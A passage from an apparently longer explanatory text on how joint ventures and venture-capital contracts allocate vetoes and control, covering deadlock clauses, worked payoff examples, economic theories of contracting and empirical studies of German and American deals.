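The size of a partner's stake may matter later even if it matters little when the partners sign. In the MIT Sloan Management Review sample, 44% of the ventures had a clause that took away some or all of a minority partner's rights if its stake fell below a stated level. The most common level was 10%, used in 38% of those clauses. At Cingular Wireless, for example, BellSouth would have lost its seats on the committee that made all the venture's decisions if its stake had fallen below 10%. Such clauses reassure the majority partner that a partner with very little at stake cannot hold up the business.

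A voting threshold can have the same effect even if the agreement has no clause removing a partner's rights. If a budget needs 90% of the votes, a partner with 12% can block it, but once that partner's stake falls to 9%, the others can pass the budget with their 91%.

A minority joint-venture partner whose vetoes depend on its percentage stake could lose them through dilution if it cannot afford to join a large capital increase. A venture investor normally doesn't face this risk, because the model venture list lapses when too few preferred shares remain outstanding, and issuing new shares to others doesn't reduce that number. The AWAC charter limited the risk for Alumina, which would not be diluted for failing to contribute to the part of a year's equity request above $1 billion. If Alcoa paid Alumina's share of that part, the partners would have to agree on some other compensation for Alcoa.

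Under BioAmber's agreement, if Mitsui declines to buy its share of certain optional new equity and BioAmber buys it instead, Mitsui's right to dividends shrinks but it keeps all its vetoes. Partners usually treat a missed mandatory contribution more harshly. Bakar and colleagues list the loss of voting rights among the common penalties.

### Decisions that nobody listed

In a venture-backed company, the board and the managers normally make any decision that is not on the veto list. The AWAC and BioAmber agreements have a similar rule. AWAC's council decided unlisted matters by majority vote, and BioAmber's board has all the management powers that the two lists do not restrict. In both ventures one side had a majority, so the larger partner could usually decide unlisted matters alone.

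In a 50:50 venture with an equally divided board, an unlisted decision that reaches the board still needs support from both partners. Shortening the veto list therefore does little to let the company act without their joint approval, unless the agreement also says what managers may decide alone. Ankura found that 61% of the agreements it analysed were silent on unlisted decisions. (No whole number of agreements out of 30 gives 61%, so Ankura presumably used a slightly different sample here.) Ankura recommends adding a sentence that leaves all unlisted day-to-day operating decisions to management.

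Bakar and colleagues note that state statutes supply default rules for issues an agreement doesn't cover. But a default rule that requires a majority does not help two equal owners who disagree.

The 61% figure may overstate the confusion, though. Ankura acknowledges that the chief executive's delegated powers are often in internal policy documents that it could not always see. Bamford and colleagues recommend such a document, a governance framework with a table of delegated authorities. Ankura also accepts that partners may reasonably withhold some of the remaining decisions from managers who are on loan from one partner, because the other partner may see a broad delegation as giving its rival control.

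### What agreements provide for a deadlock

Ankura also checked what its 30 agreements for 50:50 ventures said about disputes. An agreement could contain several of these provisions:

| Provision | Share of agreements |
|---|---|
| Escalation to more senior people at the partners | 80% |
| Binding arbitration | 57% |
| A solution designed for particular deadlocks, such as a default budget | 43% |
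| The old budget carries over (included in the row above) | 30% |
| Exit from the venture or its termination | 27% |
| Non-binding mediation | 17% |

Escalation passes a dispute to people who have more authority but may know less about the problem, and gives them a limited time to settle it. At AWAC, senior executives had 14 days, and the two chief executives then had 21. If they failed, either partner could go to court. A court could have decided whether Alcoa had broken the charter, but not whether a new refinery was a good investment. Ankura considers standard dispute clauses too cumbersome for the disagreements partners are most likely to have, which are over budgets, investment and senior appointments.

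Ankura regards the shortage of exit rights and tailored solutions as a serious weakness, but its review does not show that ventures without them do worse. The review reports that 50:50 ventures last longer on average than other joint ventures, and it cites a 1991 analysis of 49 cross-border ventures in which equally owned ones were more likely to meet the partners' objectives. Two partners who know that neither can outvote the other may be more willing to compromise, and an easy exit could weaken that incentive. Ankura's *At-Will Exit in JV Agreements* (2022) says that terms that make leaving harder encourage partners to resolve their disputes.

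A survey by the consultancy BCG found that as many as one in three failed ventures could trace at least part of their problems to their boards. But BCG groups together unclear decision rights, undisciplined procedures and directors who put their own company first, so the figure does not show how many ventures failed because of a deadlock, or how many a better clause would have saved.

### Casting votes and sole-risk projects

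A casting vote gives one side the final say on agreed subjects. When Shell and Cosan formed Raízen, a Brazilian fuel business, in 2010, they split it into separate 50:50 ventures, and each gave up voting control of one in return for control of the other. According to Ankura, Shell had 51% of the votes in the company that refined and sold fuel, and Cosan had 51% in the one that made biofuels.

According to Ankura, the partners in a chemical venture in the Middle East took turns appointing the chair each year. The chair could break ties on changes of 5% to 10% in the operating budget and on capital projects worth $1 million to $3 million. This arrangement suits decisions that a partner can accept losing, but it would be risky for a merger, which the other partner could not reverse when its turn came.

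A sole-risk clause lets one partner go ahead without the other, at its own expense. The 2016 AWAC charter included one that would take effect only after a change of control at Alcoa or Alumina. Suppose another company had bought Alumina and then proposed a new mine on AWAC's land. If Alcoa had not approved the plan within 180 days, the company could have gone ahead alone, provided the mine did not materially interfere with existing projects. It would have kept all the output, but it would have paid every cost of the project, a fair market price for the bauxite it consumed, and compensation to Alcoa for any unavoidable loss of sales caused by the work.

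Much of that clause concerns shared land, equipment and staff, so that a partner does not pay for a project it rejected. If construction started more than 18 months late, the proposer would need the other partner's approval after all. Ankura found sole-risk clauses in only 12% of 50:50 ventures. They are more common in oil and gas exploration and production, where partners can more easily separate the costs and revenues of one investment from the rest. They would not help partners who disagreed about who should be chief executive.

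### Default budgets and outside experts

If partners cannot agree on a budget, the company still has to pay its staff. A carry-over clause applies last year's budget until they agree, sometimes with an increase for inflation. If last year's budget was $100 million and the increase is 3%, the venture can spend $103 million. It could keep operating but could not fund a proposed new production line, so the clause favours the partner who wants things to stay as they are. If costs rise by 8%, the venture will have to cut even existing operations.

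Last year's budget would be a poor guide for a mine that has not yet opened. The *Joint Venture Agreement* (2010) for Rosemont, a copper project in Arizona, gave the operator a narrower emergency power. If no approved programme covered the work and the management committee had given no directions, the operator could act alone, in good faith, to keep the property in good standing or prevent waste. For example, it could presumably pay the annual fees on the mining rights while the partners argued about whether to build the mine.

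Partners can avoid some annual disputes by agreeing on a policy in advance. More than half of the ventures in the MIT Sloan Management Review sample had an agreed policy on distributing cash. AWAC's companies had to pay out half of each quarter's net income plus other available cash, so the partners did not need to negotiate every dividend. Changing that policy required four votes.

Rosemont's partners also had a way to get a new budget. If the minority partner rejected the majority's proposal, it could prepare its own, and an independent expert would choose between them. If the expert must choose one proposal unchanged, both partners have a reason to be moderate. For example, if the majority asks for $80 million, the minority offers $60 million and the expert thinks $68 million is right, the minority wins because its budget is closer. The majority would have won by asking for $74 million.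 Ankura found this kind of arbitration in only one of the 30 agreements it studied.

The method works only for questions that an outsider can judge, which may include the budget for a planned mine. In an aerospace and defence venture described by Ankura, an independent director had an even narrower role and could vote only to decide whether a business opportunity fell within the venture's agreed scope.

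### Selling out

A put option lets its holder make someone else buy its shares, so it is only worth having if the buyer can afford them. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, Mitsui could sell its whole stake in the Sarnia venture if BioAmber paid certain contractors more than a set amount despite Mitsui's disapproval. The contents list of BioAmber's *Joint Venture Agreement* also shows a Mitsui put option during construction of the first plant. BioAmber could therefore overrule Mitsui on construction spending, but might have to buy it out. This kind of put lets the project go ahead while making the majority partner consider how much it wants the disputed action.

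Rights like this are unusual in ordinary exit clauses. Of the 81 agreements that Ankura studied for its 2022 article, 60% let at least one partner leave without a specific cause, but only 5% of those used a put, a call (a right to make the other partner sell) or a related mechanism. Ankura says puts and calls are more common when a particular event, such as a default, triggers the exit. Partners negotiate most exits rather than follow the agreement's terms mechanically, and the terms mainly affect each side's bargaining position.

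Joint ventures with a minority partner usually end in a buyout. Among 248 joint ventures that had ended, one partner had bought out the other in 77% of those with a minority partner and 58% of the rest, according to MIT Sloan Management Review. Mitsui raised its stake in the Sarnia plant from 30% to 40% in February 2016, according to BioAmber (2016). The following year, BioAmber agreed to buy out Mitsui, according to PCI Magazine's *BioAmber Releases Second Quarter Financials, Announces Acquisition of Sarnia Facility* (2017). The plant was already running by then, so the buyout was probably not an exercise of the construction put.

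Majority partners sometimes give shared governance as a reason for buying out their partners. When Alcoa agreed to acquire Alumina Limited in 2024, it said the deal would "simplify governance" and give it more flexibility. In 2019, Hudbay, the mining company that had inherited the Rosemont venture, bought out a partner that held only 7.95%. Hudbay paid $45 million at once, promised another $30 million in instalments and took on about $25 million of debt, according to Fasken's *HudBay Minerals Inc. Acquires Interest in Rosemont Copper Project JV* (2019). A news report, *Hudbay buys out Rosemont partner for $75m*, says the purchase removed the governance structure Hudbay shared with its partner and gave Hudbay more freedom over financing. The purchase also ended the partner's rights to buy some of the mine's output and to earn a larger stake, so we can't tell how much of the price was for ending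 the partner's say in decisions.

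## Why put some actions on the list and leave others to the managers?

Managers lose time when they have to ask for consent to an action on the veto list, and the company loses more if the veto holder refuses a good proposal. But if an action is left off the list, managers may risk the veto holder's money in a way it would never have chosen. Economists have offered several accounts of which actions should need consent. Most of these accounts deal with lenders, or with firms that trade with each other, so not all of their arguments apply neatly to venture investors.

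### Two gambles

Suppose the example company's first product has failed and its managers have two options left. They can sell the company for $6 million, or they can turn the offer down and put everything into a new business, which will end in either a $40 million sale or nothing. The investor still has its $5 million preference and 25% of the shares. On average, each side can expect the following:

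| Choice | Investor | Common stock | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell now | $5 million | $1 million | $6 million |
| New business, 10% chance of success | $1 million | $3 million | $4 million |
| New business, 20% chance of success | $2 million | $6 million | $8 million |

If the chance of success is 10%, the new business is worth $2 million less than the sale. The founders and staff still prefer it, because they expect $3 million from it and would get only $1 million from the sale. Most of the money they would be risking is the investor's. The investor's expected payoff would fall from $5 million to $1 million, so it would veto the new business if it could, and the veto would prevent the $2 million loss in value.

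At 20%, the new business is worth $2 million more than the sale, so the company ought to try it. But the value of the investor's stake would drop from $5 million to $2 million, so the investor would still refuse. The same veto now blocks something valuable, unless the two sides can strike a bargain.

The two sides can strike a bargain, because the common shareholders gain $5 million from the new business and the investor loses only $3 million. The founders may have no cash to offer, but they can promise the investor more of the $40 million. The investor needs at least $25 million of it, since a 20% chance of $25 million is worth the $5 million it would get from the sale. The founders and staff could promise up to $35 million and still expect $1 million. If the sides share the gain equally, the investor takes $30 million and the common shareholders $10 million. They could arrange this by raising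 the liquidation preference to $30 million. If the chance of success is only 10%, no such bargain exists, because even the whole $40 million would be worth only $4 million to the investor, less than the $5 million from the sale.

Bargaining could also protect an investor who had no veto. At 10%, the investor could offer the founders and staff $3 million of its preference if they agreed to sell. They would receive $4 million instead of an expected $3 million, and the investor would keep $2 million instead of an expected $1 million. So if both sides knew the odds and could bargain freely, the company would make the better choice with or without a veto, and the veto would only determine who paid whom. Economists call this the Coase theorem. A theory of veto lists therefore has to explain what goes wrong with the bargaining, or what people do differently because they expect it.

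The NVCA list omits a change of business, so to block one the investor would have to rely on the list's vetoes over new shares and debt. Those would help only if the new business needed outside money.

### Who pays when there is no veto?

Lenders face the same problem as the investor. Smith and Warner (1979), in *On financial contracting*, observed that when a company's debt is risky, shareholders who maximise the value of their own stake can reduce the value of both the company and its bonds. They studied how debt contracts control this conflict, mainly through covenants. A covenant is a promise to do or not do something, such as not to pay dividends above a certain amount.

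Founders have their own reason to accept such promises. Suppose everyone expects, at the time of the investment, a one-in-four chance that the company will face the 10% gamble. An investor with no veto and no hope of bargaining expects to lose a quarter of $4 million, so it will pay $1 million less for its shares. The freedom to gamble is worth a quarter of $2 million, or $500,000, to the founders and staff. That is less than the $1 million they would give up to keep it, so they would do better to offer the veto.

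If the company is equally likely to face the 20% gamble, a veto that blocked the new business every time would waste a quarter of $2 million, or $500,000, which cancels the benefit. If the sides managed to renegotiate half the time, the waste would fall to $250,000 and the veto would be worth having again. Nash (2003) calls this weighing of costs and benefits the "costly contracting hypothesis". Covenants prevent actions that reduce the company's value, but they also restrict its investment and financing, so the company chooses the terms that maximize its value. Mansi, Qi and Wald also count the costs of negotiating and enforcing the covenants.

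Venture preferred stock isn't debt, but the argument applies reasonably well to a struggling company, where the liquidation preference works much like a lender's fixed claim. One would therefore expect an investor's list to cover the actions that worry lenders, and the NVCA list does restrict dividends, borrowing and higher-ranking claims. The theory is less helpful for deciding which of a company's many risky decisions belong on the list, since almost any product launch could shift some risk onto the investor.

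### Why not just forbid bad decisions?

A clause that allowed only projects worth more than the alternative would stop the 10% gamble and let the 20% gamble through. Gârleanu and Zwiebel (2003), in *Design and Renegotiation of Debt Covenants*, consider a similar clause and doubt that courts could enforce it. Lenders therefore tie covenants to things an outsider can check, such as financial ratios. A veto list has the same limitation, because a judge can recognise a merger or a loan above $1 million but will struggle to recognise a bad bet. The list therefore covers good and bad mergers alike, and the veto holder has to decide which to allow.

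That still leaves hundreds of actions that a judge could recognise. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, explain why a contract should name only some of them. They distinguish specific rights, which the contract names, from residual rights, which cover everything else. The owner of a machine has the residual rights and may use it in any way not signed away. A lender that took the machine as security may have the specific right to stop its sale, and each item on a veto list is a right of that kind. Tirole (1999), in *Incomplete Contracts*, treats a decision right as the right to pick from an allowed set of decisions. In those terms, a veto list lets the managers keep choosing, but from a smaller set.

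Grossman and Hart use the example of a power station built next to a coal mine to show why it is hard to list every right in a contract. The station could easily contract for the right to decide where the mine digs. But the coal might contain too much ash or any of many other impurities, and a different right would matter in each case. At some point it becomes easier to give one side general control than to keep adding to the list.

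The side with general control should usually be the one whose effort matters most. In Grossman and Hart's model, two managers sign a contract and then each puts in effort that no contract can specify. Later they learn which production decisions they need, and they bargain over them at no cost. They always reach the efficient decision and share the gain from agreement equally. The damage happens earlier, because each manager chooses an effort level *a* that satisfies

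½ × (∂*B*/∂*a* without agreement) + ½ × (∂*B*/∂*a* with agreement) = 0,

where *B* is that manager's benefit after costs. Half the weight falls on a breakdown in bargaining that never actually happens.

In their example, a printer and a publisher have a contract for one print run, so the printer, who owns the press, decides whether there will be a second. Suppose the publisher could spend $10,000 on promotion that would make a second run worth $15,000. Once the publisher has spent the money, the printer can refuse to print, so the two will split the $15,000 evenly. The publisher would get back only $7,500, so it doesn't promote the book, and they lose a project that would have made $5,000. Founders would be in the publisher's position if investors could veto every product launch.

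Grossman and Hart conclude that a firm should control the decisions that hardly affect the other firm. On this reasoning, founders should choose their own suppliers and engineers, because those choices rarely affect the investor's return much, whereas issuing a new class of stock that ranks ahead of the investor's can wipe out that return.

The model supports that division only loosely. It assumes that the parties cannot specify any later decisions in advance, so the contract can only assign control of a whole firm's assets. Grossman and Hart admit that extending the model to a mixture of named and unnamed rights is "by no means straightforward". The model gives a good reason to leave the unlisted decisions with someone in particular, which most of the 50:50 joint ventures in Ankura's review failed to do expressly, but it is less useful for choosing which actions to list.

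### Should control depend on how the company is doing?

Founders often want things besides money, such as the satisfaction of running their own company. In *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting*, Aghion and Bolton (1992) study an entrepreneur who starts with no money and cares about both money and this satisfaction, and an investor who cares only about money. They ask whether a contract can align their aims and, where it can't, who should have control.

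Suppose the investor receives all the money that a company makes, and its founder values staying in charge at $3 million. The money depends on how the year goes:

| | Continue | Sell | Better choice, counting the founder's $3 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good year | $18 million | $20 million | Continue (21 against 20) |
| Bad year | $4 million | $8 million | Sell (8 against 7) |

An investor with control would sell in both years. In a good year that is a mistake, but the founder doesn't have the $2 million needed to persuade the investor to continue. A founder with control would rather continue in both years. In a bad year the investor could pay the founder $3 million or more to sell, which produces the right decision but leaves the investor with at most $5 million. If good and bad years are equally likely, the investor can expect no more than $11.5 million. A company that needed $12 million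 to start would not find an investor on those terms.

If the founder has control in good years and the investor in bad ones, whoever is in control makes the right choice, and the investor expects $13 million. Ordinary debt works roughly this way, since a borrower keeps control while it pays and can lose control if it defaults. One of the main results in *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* concerns when standard debt is the best arrangement. Bolton later wrote that work on corporate finance before this paper had not dealt with contingent control or renegotiation at all. However, Vauhkonen (2002), in a comment on the paper, showed that its main finding on contingent control holds only if an additional condition is met.

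The example company shows a similar pattern even if its founders care only about money. The next table gives the chance of success above which each side would prefer the $40 million gamble to a sale at the price offered:

| Sale offer | Founders and staff | Best for the company | Investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 million | 3.3% | 15% | 50% |
| $12 million | 23.3% | 30% | 50% |
| $20 million | 50% | 50% | 50% |
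| $24 million | 60% | 60% | 60% |

When the company is worth little, the founders and staff are far too willing to gamble and the investor far too reluctant. From $20 million upwards the investor would convert to common stock, so everyone wants the same thing and a veto over this gamble would be pointless. (The agreement would not be so perfect if the gamble could also end in, say, a $10 million sale.)

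That suggests a list that tightens when the company does badly and loosens when it recovers. Kaplan and Stromberg (2003) found such shifts in the board and voting rights of American venture investors, but the NVCA veto list applies however the company performs, until it lapses. Joint-venture partners sometimes move control in the opposite direction. At Solae, Bunge's right to appoint the chief financial officer depended on good results, perhaps because DuPont, the majority partner, wanted to be free to fix the business when results were poor.

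### What vetoes do to managers' initiative

Someone with the right to approve a proposal may know too little to judge it. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A superior who knows little about the options will usually accept her subordinate's proposal, because an alternative she picked herself might be worse. The subordinate then has the real authority. If she investigates, she may overrule him in favour of a project she prefers, and a subordinate who expects this has less reason to look for good projects.

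In their model, the superior learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate learns it with probability *e*. Her best project would earn her *B*. His favourite would earn her only α*B*, where α is at most 1 and measures how far she can trust his choice. Before the cost of investigating, she expects

- *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* if she keeps the right to overrule him, and
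- *e*α*B* + (1 − *e*)*EB* if he has the final say.

Suppose *B* is $10 million and the superior learns the facts half the time. The subordinate works harder when he has the final say, so *e* is 60% when he has it and 40% when he doesn't. If α is 0.5, the superior expects $6 million when she keeps the decision and $5 million when she gives it up. If α is 0.9, she expects $6.8 million when she keeps it and $7.4 million when she gives it up. She should give up decisions on which their interests are close, even though he will sometimes choose a project that isn't her favourite.

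A veto probably harms initiative less than Aghion and Tirole's model implies. The superior in that model can substitute her own project, whereas a venture investor can only refuse the managers' project. If the investor rejects their plan, the managers can propose their second choice.

Restricting some actions can even increase a subordinate's initiative. Aghion and Tirole consider a project that the subordinate already knows will benefit him and hurt his superior. In a company, this might be a contract to buy supplies from a founder's own firm at twice the market price. If that project is always available, the subordinate has less reason to search for a better one. They propose banning the project if both sides can identify it in advance, and using a contingent veto if its effects become clear only later. This is closer to a real veto list than anything in the general model, because it restricts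 a few known temptations and leaves the subordinate free to make other decisions.

Aghion and Tirole also derive a rule for dividing up many decisions when the subordinate might otherwise refuse the job. The superior should keep a decision if it matters a lot to her relative to him, or if she can't trust his choice. They find this consistent with the practice of large companies, where headquarters traditionally keep control of long-term investment, advertising and union bargaining, which affect the rest of the firm, and leave manufacturing and purchasing to the divisions. But they say that only more thorough studies could settle the matter.

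A superior can also keep some control without requiring prior approval, by letting a project start and stopping it later if it turns out badly. Since stopping is expensive, she will do it only when the loss is large, so the subordinate keeps much of his initiative. This works for a marketing campaign, which the company can cancel after a month, but not for a merger, because it may be too late to undo by the time the investor sees the results.

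Another problem with long lists is that the more decisions a superior has to supervise, the less she learns about each. In Aghion and Tirole's model, she also checks less when the decision is urgent. An investor with vetoes in 20 companies and a two-day deadline may approve whatever it is sent. Aghion and Tirole suggest that a superior with many subordinates can build a reputation for intervening only in important matters. A venture fund is well placed to do this because founders talk to each other.

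### Why lists may start out too strict

Founders generally know more than investors about what they could do with the investors' money. In Gârleanu and Zwiebel's model, an entrepreneur borrows to start a project and may later have a chance to expand it. Expansion always shifts some value from the lender to the entrepreneur. Both sides can see whether expansion would be worthwhile overall, but only the entrepreneur knows how much value it would shift, unless the lender pays to find out. The original contract specifies who decides whether to expand, and the parties can renegotiate it at a cost.

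Suppose half of all founders could shift $1 million from an investor to themselves, and the other half could shift $5 million. An investor who can't tell them apart would charge $3 million for leaving the decision to the founders. The first group would overpay by $2 million, so they offer the investor a veto instead if asking for consent later would cost them less than that. Founders who refuse to give a veto then look like members of the second group, and the investor charges them more. Many founders therefore accept stricter terms than they would if investors knew how much each founder could shift.

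The model predicts that contracts will start strict and that later changes will mostly loosen them. Gârleanu and Zwiebel (2009) say this matches the evidence on debt covenants, which lenders frequently waive and never tighten. Under this model, frequent waivers don't prove that a list was badly drafted.

Gârleanu and Zwiebel acknowledge that their theory conflicts with Grossman and Hart's. Control should go to the founders, who do the work, if effort matters most, but to the investor, who has less to do and knows less, if hidden information matters most. The young companies that use these lists have both problems, so the two theories imply opposite answers about who should have control. A list confined to large and unusual actions is a plausible compromise, because it protects the investor where hidden information could cost it most and interferes little with daily work.

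The choice also depends on how easily the parties can renegotiate. Gârleanu and Zwiebel cite Smith and Warner's argument that public bonds have looser covenants than private loans because many scattered bondholders will find it hard to agree on a waiver. By the same reasoning, a company whose preferred stock is spread over ten funds should have a shorter list than one with a single investor, or should let a majority of the funds consent for all of them.

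The explanation doesn't cover every change to a loan. Luneva (2025) separates short-term waivers from amendments that change a covenant for years. Amendments often happen when the borrower hasn't broken a covenant, and they have little to do with its financial health. Luneva concludes that theories of waivers, including Gârleanu and Zwiebel's, are not enough to explain amendments.

### A rough test for each item

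These theories fit different parts of a contract, as Bienz and Walz (2006), in *Evolution of Decision and Control Rights in Venture Capital Contracts*, found for German venture deals. None of them offers a formula for choosing the items on a list. The following test is a simplification that combines some of their arguments: list a kind of action if

*p* × *L* × *r* > *c*.

Here *p* is the chance that, without a veto, the managers would choose against the veto holder's interest. *L* is the loss if they do, and *r* is the chance that a review would stop them. The cost of asking, *c*, includes delay, lost initiative and the average cost of wrong refusals. The numbers below are invented, but they show how the test works for one decision of each kind:

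| Action | *p* | *L* | *r* | *p* × *L* × *r* | *c* | List it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling the company | 20% | $3 million | 90% | $540,000 | $300,000 | Yes |
| Borrowing $3 million | 10% | $2 million | 50% | $100,000 | $20,000 | Yes |
| Borrowing $50,000 | 10% | $50,000 | 50% | $2,500 | $20,000 | No |
| Buying from a founder's own firm | 50% | $60,000 | 80% | $24,000 | $10,000 | Yes |
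| Hiring a finance chief | 10% | $1 million | 40% | $40,000 | $20,000 | Yes |
| Hiring an engineer | 5% | $50,000 | 10% | $250 | $2,000 | No |

A sale of the company belongs on the list even though asking for the investor's consent is expensive. The $300,000 cost might consist of $100,000 for lawyers and delay, plus an expected loss of $200,000 from a 10% chance that the investor wrongly refuses a deal worth $2 million more than the alternative. Hiring an engineer meets almost none of the criteria for the list. The founders want a good engineer as much as the investor does, they can dismiss a bad one, and the investor probably can't tell which is which from a CV.

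The two loans show why debt clauses have thresholds. With these figures, a loan is worth listing only if the possible loss exceeds $400,000, which is *c* / (*p* × *r*). The same formula gives $25,000 for contracts with insiders. Insider contracts should have a far lower threshold than loans because managers are much more likely to choose badly when they are on both sides of the deal, and an investor can often spot the problem by comparing prices.

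Real lists match this only partly. The NVCA list has no general item on insider contracts. The most likely reason is the courts' fairness test for directors with a conflict of interest, which discourages bad deals and lets the company recover some of the loss, so both *p* and *L* are smaller than the table assumes. Joint-venture partners who have waived their managers' duties of loyalty can't rely on that protection, and BioAmber's agreement with Mitsui lists contracts with either partner's affiliates. But at AWAC, the $50 million threshold for related-party deals was no lower than the one for acquisitions.

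The test also depends on whose loss counts. The 10% gamble would cost the investor $4 million but the company as a whole only $2 million, because the founders and staff would gain the other $2 million. An investor drafting for itself will use the larger figure and write a longer list than the two sides would choose together. If the investor pays for its vetoes through the share price, it has a reason to use the smaller figure.

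A drafter also can't safely apply the test to one item at a time. If a fund has time for 20 careful reviews a year and its lists produce 100 requests, *r* falls for every request, including one to sell a company. An item that barely passes on its own may then do more harm than good.

*p* is hardest to estimate once a list is in force, because managers don't usually bring proposals they expect the investor to reject. Aghion and Tirole warn that counts of overruled proposals miss this self-censorship. If an investor refuses only one request in 50, the list may be full of pointless items, or it may have deterred the managers from proposing their worst ideas.

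## Which vetoes do venture contracts contain, and how are they used?

Researchers need real contracts, rather than model documents or theories, to learn what investors actually sign. Shareholders' agreements are normally private, so researchers have had to find an investor or lender willing to share its files, or use the charters that companies must file publicly. Much of the evidence is therefore old, and the most detailed count of individual vetoes comes from German contracts signed between 1990 and 2004.

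### How common is each veto?

KfW, Germany's largest promotional bank, used state money to refinance part of what venture funds invested. To qualify, a fund had to submit all the details of its deal, including the shareholders' agreement and the business plan. Bienz and Walz drew a random sample of 300 companies from these files and were able to use 290. Their sample covers 464 financing rounds and 91 investors. The table shows how often the investor could veto each kind of decision:

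| Decision | All rounds | First round | Second round | Third round or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the shareholders' agreement | 98% | 97% | 98% | 100% |
| Dissolving the company | 93% | 93% | 93% | 92% |
| Distributing profits (veto at board level) | 89% | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| Changing the capital structure, for example by issuing shares | 86% | 83% | 89% | 91% |
| Selling assets | 81% | 83% | 79% | 77% |
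| Certain financial decisions, such as capital spending or hedging | 69% | 70% | 73% | 56% |
| Distributing profits (veto at shareholder level) | 68% | 60% | 76% | 85% |
| Other decisions, such as starting a lawsuit | 67% | 69% | 65% | 64% |
| Changing the number of employees | 60% | 58% | 65% | 56% |
| Changing the business plan | 52% | 52% | 58% | 35% |

Some files were incomplete, so the figures for all rounds rest on between 250 and 418 rounds each.

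More than half of the investors could veto changes in the number of employees or in the business plan, decisions that the American NVCA model charter leaves to the board and managers. German investors in those years therefore often had a say in operating decisions, much as a joint-venture partner might.

The high figures near the top of the table partly reflect German law. Anyone with more than 25% of a company's equity can block changes to the shareholders' agreement, changes to the capital structure and dissolution, even without a negotiated veto. A holder of more than 50% of the votes can also block a distribution of profits. The average investor in the sample had 34% of the votes, so many would have had some of these vetoes anyway. The figures for hiring, hedging and business plans are better evidence of what investors bargained for, because those vetoes had to come from a contract.

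Even investors with little or no equity bargained for vetoes. Of those with less than 25% of the equity, 64% could block a change in the capital structure. Among investors with only debt-like claims, 85% could veto changes to the shareholders' agreement, 44% a change in the line of business and 37% a change in the number of employees.

Vetoes were useful even to investors with a majority stake. Among investors with 50% to 75% of the equity, 63% could veto certain financial decisions, such as currency trades. Managers would not normally put such a trade to a shareholder vote unless a clause required it.

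These percentages may not hold for other countries or for today's contracts. All the investors had applied for KfW's support, and some were public funds that preferred lending to buying shares. The study also records only whether a contract contains each veto, so a veto over all capital spending counts the same as one that applies only above €5 million. The second would barely restrict a small company's spending.

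### Votes and board seats

Vetoes are only one source of an investor's control. Kaplan and Stromberg obtained American contracts from 14 venture capital firms, covering 213 investments in 119 companies between December 1986 and April 1999. They separately measured each side's share of the company's value, votes and board seats, combining the holdings of all the venture investors in each company, typically four.

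Together, the investors were entitled to roughly half of the equity value, the founders to 30%, and employees and others to the rest. The investors had a majority of the votes in 53% of rounds, even if managers met all their targets and earned all their shares. But they had a majority of the board in only 25% of rounds. The founders had a board majority in 14%, and neither side had one in the remaining 61%, where directors chosen by agreement between the two sides usually had the deciding votes.

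The example investor holds 25% of the votes, a smaller stake than was typical in this sample, so it relies more on its vetoes. Even when investors hold a majority as a group, that majority does not protect a small fund that the others can outvote.

All 14 firms had a relationship with the researchers, and only five supplied every deal from a recent fund or from a particular partner. The sample also lacks 41% of the venture rounds that the 119 companies completed. Kaplan and Stromberg think the investors in their sample were probably better than average, which would make the contracts a good guide to what sophisticated investors wanted but a less reliable guide to the whole market.

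### Which companies accept longer lists?

If vetoes protect the fixed part of an investor's claim, as the lending theories suggest, a larger fixed claim should come with more of them. Bengtsson (2011), in *Covenants in Venture Capital Contracts*, found this pattern. Contracts with higher fixed payoffs contained 1.6 more covenants than contracts with lower ones. (Studies of venture contracts use "covenant" for a veto over a listed action.)

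Suppose the example investor had negotiated a preference of $10 million instead of $5 million, while keeping its 25% stake. It would then receive $10 million at any sale price between $10 million and $40 million, a range twice as wide as before. The price would matter to the founders but not to the investor in many more possible sales, so the investor would have more reason to want a say.

A strong bargaining position could produce the same correlation, since an investor that can insist on a $10 million preference can probably insist on extra vetoes too. But Bengtsson found that contracts that did not require an investor majority on the board had 0.6 more covenants than contracts that did, and we would expect the reverse if bargaining power were the whole explanation. Investors seem to use vetoes partly as a replacement for board control. In Kaplan and Stromberg's sample, in contrast, votes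 and board seats tended to go together.

Covenants were also more common when fewer venture investors took part in a round. That fits Smith and Warner's argument that waivers are easier to get from a few lenders than from many.

The evidence on a company's age is mixed. Kaplan and Stromberg found that investors were almost 30% more likely to have voting control if the company had no revenue yet, and 20% less likely if a founder had previously taken a company public or sold it to a public one. This would fit with investors demanding the most control over young companies, which they know least about. But Bengtsson found more covenants in older companies, and Bienz and Walz found no significant link between age and vetoes. One possible reason young companies don't have more vetoes is that a veto over selling assets or borrowing matters little when a company owns nothing and no bank would lend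 to it. Investors in such a company may care more about being able to replace the management.

A founder's record also mattered in Germany, where founders who had run a company before gave investors fewer vetoes over operating decisions. Companies with audited accounts gave investors fewer vetoes overall, perhaps because their income and assets were easier to check.

All these results concern the number of vetoes, which does not show how strict they are. A contract with eight vetoes and generous exceptions may restrict managers less than one with four strict vetoes.

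### Control that depends on results

Some terms in the American contracts change with events, unlike the NVCA veto list. Kaplan and Stromberg found at least one such contingent term in 73% of rounds, but many of these terms only took shares away from founders who left. Excluding those, 53% of rounds had a contingent term.

Most of the remaining terms concerned money. The investors' or founders' votes depended on the company's financial results in only 5.6% of rounds, and board seats did in 0.5%. It was much more common for investors to gain board rights if the company missed a dividend or failed to buy back their shares when required, which was a term in 19% of rounds. In practice, then, control of the board usually shifted on a missed payment, much as it would under a loan. The examples they collected include some unusual arrangements:

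- One group of investors would gain voting control if operating profit fell below an agreed amount.
- Another would gain three extra board seats if the company's net worth fell too low.
- A third would gain a board majority if the company did not recruit a chief executive within nine months.
- One founder could veto a sale of the company for three years, as long as it achieved at least 80% of its planned revenue and pre-tax profit.

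The last of these is a founder's veto that depends on the company's performance. Suppose the plan was for revenue of $10 million and a pre-tax profit of $1 million. The founder could block a sale if the company made a pre-tax profit of $800,000 on revenue of $8 million, but not if it made $700,000 on revenue of $12 million. A drafter could instead give an investor a veto that applied only when results were poor. Both sides would then have to trust the accounts, and a manager close to the limit would be tempted to postpone spending until the next year.

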